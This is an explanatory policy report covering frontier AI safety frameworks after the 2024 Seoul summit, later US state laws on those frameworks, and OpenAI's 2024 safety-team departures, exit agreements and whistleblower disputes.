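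Critics were right that the promises were too weak to stop a determined company. But the promises did lead more companies to publish frameworks, and lawmakers later used the same idea.

### Who kept the promise

METR's first comparison of safety frameworks, in August 2024, covered three. By December 2025, ten months after the deadline, METR counted 12. Four companies had joined the original 16 signatories by then, so 12 of 20 had done what they promised, including 10 of the original 16.

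METR's index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, listed six signatories with no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The six include all three Chinese signatories, so the part of the agreement that Britain had advertised as a world first produced no frameworks from China. Mistral's lack of a framework is also awkward, because it is the leading French AI company and the frameworks were due by a summit in Paris.

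A company can also publish a framework without meeting the commitments in it. METR checked which frameworks contained particular elements. Three of these elements correspond closely to clauses II and IV: thresholds based on what a model can do, conditions for stopping deployment, and conditions for stopping development.

| Companies | Capability thresholds | Conditions for stopping deployment | Conditions for stopping development |
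|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon, xAI | Yes | Yes | No |
| Magic | Yes | No | Yes |
| Naver | No | Yes | No |
| Nvidia | No | No | Yes |
| Cohere | No | No | No |

Only six of the 20 signatories had all three. The Seoul text allows other kinds of thresholds, such as estimates of risk, so a "No" in the first column is not necessarily a breach. A framework with no conditions for stopping is harder to excuse, because every company had agreed not to develop or deploy a model in extreme cases.

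Other reviewers also found the frameworks weak in content. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored all twelve and concluded that their vague commitments make it hard to tell what a company will do or whether it has kept its word. A company that adopted every leading practice of its peers would score 54%, three times the median of about 18%. CAIP was milder about Meta's framework in February 2025, calling it "a good start" with "some glaring issues".

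Outsiders also know little about what happens inside the companies. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) rated Anthropic and xAI as having substantially implemented their frameworks, based on the companies' own survey answers. It rated OpenAI's implementation as in progress and could not determine how far Google DeepMind and Meta had implemented theirs.

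By the time of the same institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. The institute still judged that the frameworks had "weak teeth", because some lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits, or a clear statement of who makes the decision. It also advised Anthropic to reverse changes in version 3.0 of its policy. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of that policy since September 2023, five of them from 2026. The Seoul text permits such revisions, so a company can stay within its commitments by rewriting them.

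### The summits after Seoul

The governments lost interest in safety faster than the companies did. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, anticipated this in *The AI Seoul Summit*, where he reported that safety would be one of five topics at the next summit, in France, and might become just a part of the governance discussion. The French renamed the event the AI Action Summit, and the Montreal AI Ethics Institute later wrote that civil society groups were disappointed by its focus on AI's promise. India hosted the following summit in February 2026. When the leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies, met in France that June, they had lunch with executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies. The leaders' final texts did not mention the G7's own system for AI developers to report on their practices, according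 to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

In February 2025 CAIP called reported mass layoffs at the American AI safety institute an alarming threat to the country's ability to develop responsible AI. The United States renamed the institute that June, after Britain had renamed its own the AI Security Institute. The head of South Korea's institute told Yoo (2025), in *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says*, that members of the international network had also discussed a new name, but some objected and the proposal failed. In October 2025 he said that cooperation among the ten members remained strong. Their attention, however, was moving from theoretical dangers of the models themselves to security risks such as malicious use.

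### From promise to law

President Trump's June 2026 order left testing of frontier models voluntary, but his administration was willing to use older powers. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) recorded that the administration imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to remove public access to its Mythos system.

State legislatures made the frameworks compulsory. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The framework must describe the thresholds the developer uses to identify models that could pose a catastrophic risk, a requirement close to clause II of the Seoul commitments. SB 53 adds an important duty to comply, so a California developer that ignores its own framework now breaks the law. But the developer still writes its own thresholds, and a vague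 framework is harder to violate than a precise one. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further on thresholds by asking signatories to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Paypers, a payments news site, reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that the law will apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They will have to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A first violation will carry a fine of up to $1 million. That is small for companies with such revenues, so the law's effect will depend more on publicity and the penalties for repeat violations.

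Illinois has gone furthest toward addressing Amodei's complaint that nobody could check. Its SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027, and from 2028 it will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), identified it as the first state law to require such audits.

These laws could still be overturned in court. In December 2025, President Trump signed an order against state AI laws that his administration considers a burden on innovation. The order directed the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, according to the *AI Policy Newsletter* (2025), a consultancy's digest. New York has still opened registration for the developers its law covers.

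## OpenAI in May and June: the safety team's departures and the exit agreements

The leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team left a week before the Seoul summit. The company had set up the team in July 2023 to find ways of controlling AI systems smarter than people. It gave the team four years and promised it 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured as of July 2023. Within days of the resignations, OpenAI had closed the team, and a reporter had found that the company's exit agreements were why so few former employees criticized it.

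### The end of the Superalignment team

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, announced on May 14, 2024, that he was leaving. Six months earlier he had joined other directors in firing Sam Altman, who returned within days. In a warm farewell, Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial". Jan Leike, who led the safety team with him, left at the same time and at first wrote only "I resigned."

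Leike explained his departure on May 17, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power for its research. The following week Fortune reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the team, that the team had never received the promised 20%. OpenAI had promised the computing power over four years but published no schedule, so outsiders could not tell how much the team should have received after ten months.

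OpenAI then disbanded the team, according to the June newsletter of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), a nonprofit that works on AI risk. John Schulman, another co-founder, took over the alignment work, which aims to make AI systems do what their developers intend. Fortune (2024) reported that he too had left by late August.

Altman replied to Leike the same day, agreeing that OpenAI had a lot more to do on safety and saying it was committed to doing it. On the Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *OpenAI's Safety Team Exodus*, Zvi Mowshowitz called the reply "extremely graceful" but added that it left Altman "on the hook" for the work. A day later, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published a longer statement. They wrote that there was no proven playbook for the path to AGI and promised rigorous testing and strong security. They did not mention the 20%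 or dispute that Leike's team had been short of resources.

### How the exit agreements worked

Also on May 17, Kelsey Piper (2024) reported in the Vox article *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* that OpenAI required departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticize the company. Staff were under pressure to sign because of how OpenAI paid them.

1. Much of an employee's pay came as Profit Participation Units, which are claims on the company's future profits. For many employees the units were worth more than the salary.
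2. The papers that a new employee signed included a short condition. Anyone who left had to sign a "general release" within 60 days or lose their units, including vested ones. A general release is usually just a promise not to sue, so few people gave the line much thought.
3. On leaving, the employee received a much longer contract. It included a lifetime ban on criticizing OpenAI and a duty to keep the contract itself secret.
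4. An employee who refused to sign could lose vested equity worth millions of dollars. So could one who signed and later spoke out.
5. Employees could sell their units only in tender offers, which are sales that the company organizes. OpenAI could shut a former employee out of them, which would leave that person with units on paper and no way to turn them into money.

The threat surprised lawyers because companies often pay departing staff extra in return for a promise of silence, while OpenAI was offering vested equity that staff had already earned. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that the threat was "egregious and unusual", and Business Insider repeated the remarks.

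The secrecy clause made the ban on criticism much more effective. Former employees who had signed could not explain their silence, so outsiders might take it for contentment. Current employees could not easily learn what they would face on leaving. Even praise, including Sutskever's, became hard to interpret, because readers had to wonder whether the writer was free to criticize the company.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left in April, refused to sign. He said publicly that he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it approached AGI, and that he expected to lose equity worth most of his family's wealth.

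### What Altman knew

On May 18 Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He apologized for the provision and said "i did not know this was happening and i should have". His claim about vested equity may well be true, but it does not address the main complaint, because the company never has to carry out the threat if it persuades people to sign.

Vox published Piper's second article on May 22, along with documents that made the apology harder to accept. A separation letter plainly stated that an employee had to sign a release within 60 days to keep vested units. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed that letter, and Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the nondisparagement agreement. Kwon told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that "the team did catch this ~month ago".

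Altman signed the incorporation papers, dated April 10, 2023, for the holding company that manages OpenAI's equity. Several passages gave the company wide power to take equity back or block its sale. Chief executives do sign long legal documents without reading every clause, so Altman may have known about these passages or may have signed carelessly. Carelessness is a less plausible explanation for Kwon, because the letter he signed was short and stated the condition directly.

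The documents also showed how OpenAI pressured departing staff to sign. Gizmodo reported that some had only a week to do so. According to Vox, when one employee asked for more time, a company representative warned that not signing "could impact your equity". Another employee refused the first version and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped talking about canceling his units and told him that it could prevent him from selling them.

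OpenAI announced that week that it would drop nondisparagement clauses from its standard exit papers. It also released former employees from existing clauses, except where the company had also agreed not to criticize the employee. Some people doubted that the release had reached many former employees. The post *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* borrowed an idea from companies that state on their websites that they have never received a secret warrant, and delete the line if one arrives. Former employees who are free to criticize OpenAI can safely say so, which makes silence a mild warning sign, and few had done so. The reporter who broke the story later wrote that nearly everyone had received a release and that most did not announce it. OpenAI's public statement would also have made it very hard for the company to enforce an old agreement in court.

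The dispute over what Altman knew resurfaced in Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of betraying its nonprofit mission. In April 2025, twelve former employees asked the judge for permission to file a brief, according to Fortune (2025). One of them, Todor Markov, told the court that Altman had lied to staff about how much he knew of the exit agreements. Markov worked at OpenAI at the time of the alleged lie, but by 2025 he worked for its rival Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #73* reported that Musk lost the case in May 2026. The case was about OpenAI's mission and structure, so his loss does not show whether Markov was right.

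### Aschenbrenner and the "right to warn"

OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its Superalignment team, in April 2024. He gave his side in a long podcast interview on June 4, which Zvi Mowshowitz went through in detail in *OpenAI #8*. Aschenbrenner said he had written a memo warning that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its secrets. After a serious security incident, he shared the memo with board members, and managers reprimanded him. OpenAI's stated reason for firing him was that he had sent a different document, on preparing for AGI, to three outside researchers for comment. Transformer reported that OpenAI alleged this document contained sensitive information. Aschenbrenner said he had removed anything sensitive before sending it. OpenAI has denied that his security complaint led to the dismissal. Both motives could have played a part,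 and no outside body has examined the evidence.

CAIP took his side within hours, in *Influential Safety Researcher Sounds Alarm on OpenAI's Failure to Take Security Seriously* (2024). In the body of the statement, CAIP wrote that he was "allegedly fired" for raising the alarm, but the headline presented the security failure as fact. Most of the text promoted his new essay, in which he predicted dramatically more capable AI by 2027. CAIP closed by arguing that the stakes were too high to rely on voluntary standards.

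The same day, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". VentureBeat counted eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, one current and one former. Daring Fireball's *Open Letter From AI Researchers* (2024) reprinted a passage in which the signers argued that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems but have "only weak obligations" to tell governments. The signers wrote that employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account until governments oversee them properly. Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, but most of what worried the signers was legal.

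OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record, agreed that rigorous debate mattered, and already had an anonymous hotline. It has since published its internal policy on raising concerns, which it described in January (OpenAI, 2026). The table compares the letter's four requests with what OpenAI now offers.

| What the signers asked for | What OpenAI offers |
|---|---|
| No agreements against criticism over risks, and no punishment through vested pay | OpenAI removed nondisparagement clauses from its standard exit papers in May 2024 |
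| An anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body | Staff can use an anonymous line, but OpenAI's own teams handle the reports and pass some to a board committee. Staff may also go to government agencies |
| A culture of open criticism that still protects trade secrets | OpenAI forbids retaliation against staff who raise concerns, including about safety |
| No retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels fail | Confidentiality agreements still forbid revealing trade secrets, except in disclosures that the law protects |

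The fourth request was the most contentious. A company can reasonably object that one frightened or mistaken employee could publish secrets that help a competitor or a hostile government, and OpenAI cites national security as a reason for its rule. The signers wanted to allow public disclosure only as a last resort. But no regulator was responsible for judging whether a frontier model was safe, so an employee whose managers ignored a warning had no obvious official to take it to.

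Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* raised a different problem in its title. The letter contained no example of a dangerous model or a skipped test. Kokotajlo, a signatory, told the New York Times that OpenAI was "recklessly racing" to build AGI first, a judgment readers could not check. Confidentiality agreements may explain why he and the others gave so little detail.

### CAIP's case for binding rules

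CAIP had already concluded on May 20, in "OpenAI Safety Team's Departure is a Fire Alarm", that the public should believe Leike, accept that private companies cannot manage the dangers, and support binding rules such as CAIP's draft bill. It pointed out that the "senior half" of OpenAI's safety team had quit in three months, giving up large salaries and risking their equity. Skeptics often suspected that people warned about AI in order to win regulations that would shut out competitors, but CAIP argued that this motive could not explain the departures.

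Some of the claims in the statement were wrong. CAIP included Aschenbrenner and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, in its "exodus", but OpenAI had fired both. CAIP also wrote that Leike could not get enough computing power to test OpenAI's products for safety, but his team researched how to control future systems, and other groups tested the products. A reader of CAIP's version would conclude that OpenAI was selling untested models, which Leike had not alleged.

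CAIP had a stronger case about promises. OpenAI had publicly promised the 20% and, if Fortune's sources were right, did not deliver it. Outsiders learned of the shortfall only because insiders disclosed it, and OpenAI had been paying people to stay silent. Amodei's later warning that nobody could verify company promises fits this case well.

Generalizing from OpenAI to all AI companies is harder to justify. Fortune (2024) reported that Leike joined Anthropic later in May to continue similar work, so he evidently thought that a private company could do it properly. Piper had also found no similar exit agreements at the other leading AI labs. A better argument for CAIP would have been that a law is needed for the least careful company, whatever the others do.

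The resignations are also weak evidence about whether any particular model was dangerous. An analysis in Lawfare argued that people who take AI risk very seriously would give up such influential jobs only if OpenAI had abandoned its support for safety work. It also considered that the researchers might be insincere, or that OpenAI might have already solved the problem or concluded that it would never build systems powerful enough to threaten the world. In the last two cases, closing the team would be an ordinary business decision. Altman admitted that much work remained, so OpenAI probably didn't think it had solved the problem. But managers could also have agreed with Leike about the danger and thought it was further off than he did, in which case spending less on it in 2024 was at worst a misjudgment.

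Later departures make it harder to blame the whole episode on bad feeling after the attempt to remove Altman. In August 2024, Kokotajlo told Fortune that nearly half of OpenAI's staff working on long-term risks had left. In February 2026, Tech Brew (2026) covered the closure of another group, the mission alignment team, but noted that turnover is normal at large technology companies. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left in July 2026, and Gizmodo compared the job to drumming for Spinal Tap, the fictional band whose drummers keep dying.

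Kraus did not discuss the departures in issue #77, but he had interviewed Piper about the exit agreements for a CAIP podcast episode released on July 5, 2024. The episode's description listed "the extent to which OpenAI's actions were unreasonable" as a topic, which left the question more open than CAIP's press statements had.

### Protecting people who speak up

On July 1, 2024, a lawyer for one or more anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers wrote to the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets. The letter referred to a formal complaint about OpenAI's agreements, according to the Associated Press story *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*, carried by ABC News. The whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI had made staff give up their right to government rewards for tips and required them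 to tell the company if they contacted regulators. In the complaint, they asked the SEC to pay people who report illegal agreements of this kind, according to Whistleblower Network News. OpenAI said in The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* that its policy protected employees' right to make such disclosures.

CAIP used the complaint to argue for a new law. In *OpenAI Employees File Complaint Alleging Violations of SEC Regulations* (2024), it wrote that existing statutes protect workers who report securities fraud at public companies, so they would not help a researcher at a private company who was worried about a dangerous model. That was mostly right, but CAIP went too far in suggesting that these laws cover only public companies. The SEC's rule against obstructing tips also applies to private ones. In 2023 the agency fined Monolith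 Resources, a private energy company, for making departing staff give up whistleblower rewards, one of the practices that critics alleged at OpenAI.

CAIP was right that whistleblower protections had a larger gap. Suppose an engineer learns that her company has squeezed a model's safety tests into one week, as news reports that July said OpenAI had done with GPT-4o. If no law requires the tests, rushing them is not illegal, and she has no securities fraud to report. CAIP wanted federal protection for AI employees who reveal dangers even when their employer has broken no law. It pointed out that workers in aviation, mining and food safety already had protections written for their industries.

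Members of Congress were asking similar questions. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan wrote to Altman that summer for details of OpenAI's protections and said they wanted to understand "whether federal intervention may be necessary". Senator Chuck Grassley's office had given the SEC letter to the press, according to Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate alleged restrictive non-disclosure agreements* (2024). Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. Kraus summarized it as protecting workers from retaliation for reporting security vulnerabilities, legal violations or "unaddressed AI dangers". The last category would cover the engineer with the one-week test, if she could show a real danger. CAIP endorsed the bill, which had not passed when the newsletter closed.

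CAIP had already included whistleblower protection in its 2025 Action Plan when it published a research report on the subject in June 2025. CAIP's list of work describes the report as showing how to protect whistleblowers without exposing trade secrets. Whistleblower protection was a much easier request than a federal permit system because it needed no new agency and appealed to Republicans such as Grassley who did not want to license AI models.

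California acted first. CAIP had praised the whistleblower clauses in SB 1047, a state bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. Similar clauses became law in SB 53, which also made safety frameworks compulsory. Under SB 53, a frontier developer may not punish certain employees for telling the state attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or use a contract to stop them from doing so. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. In *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy*, Rocket Drew of The Information described OpenAI's recent policy changes in the context of this law and the European Union's AI Act.

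SB 53 would have made parts of the old exit agreements unenforceable, but it protects fewer people than the "right to warn" signers wanted. It covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on a product team who noticed such a risk might have no claim. It protects reports to officials and managers, so it would not protect an employee who went to the press, as the sources for the Vox articles did.
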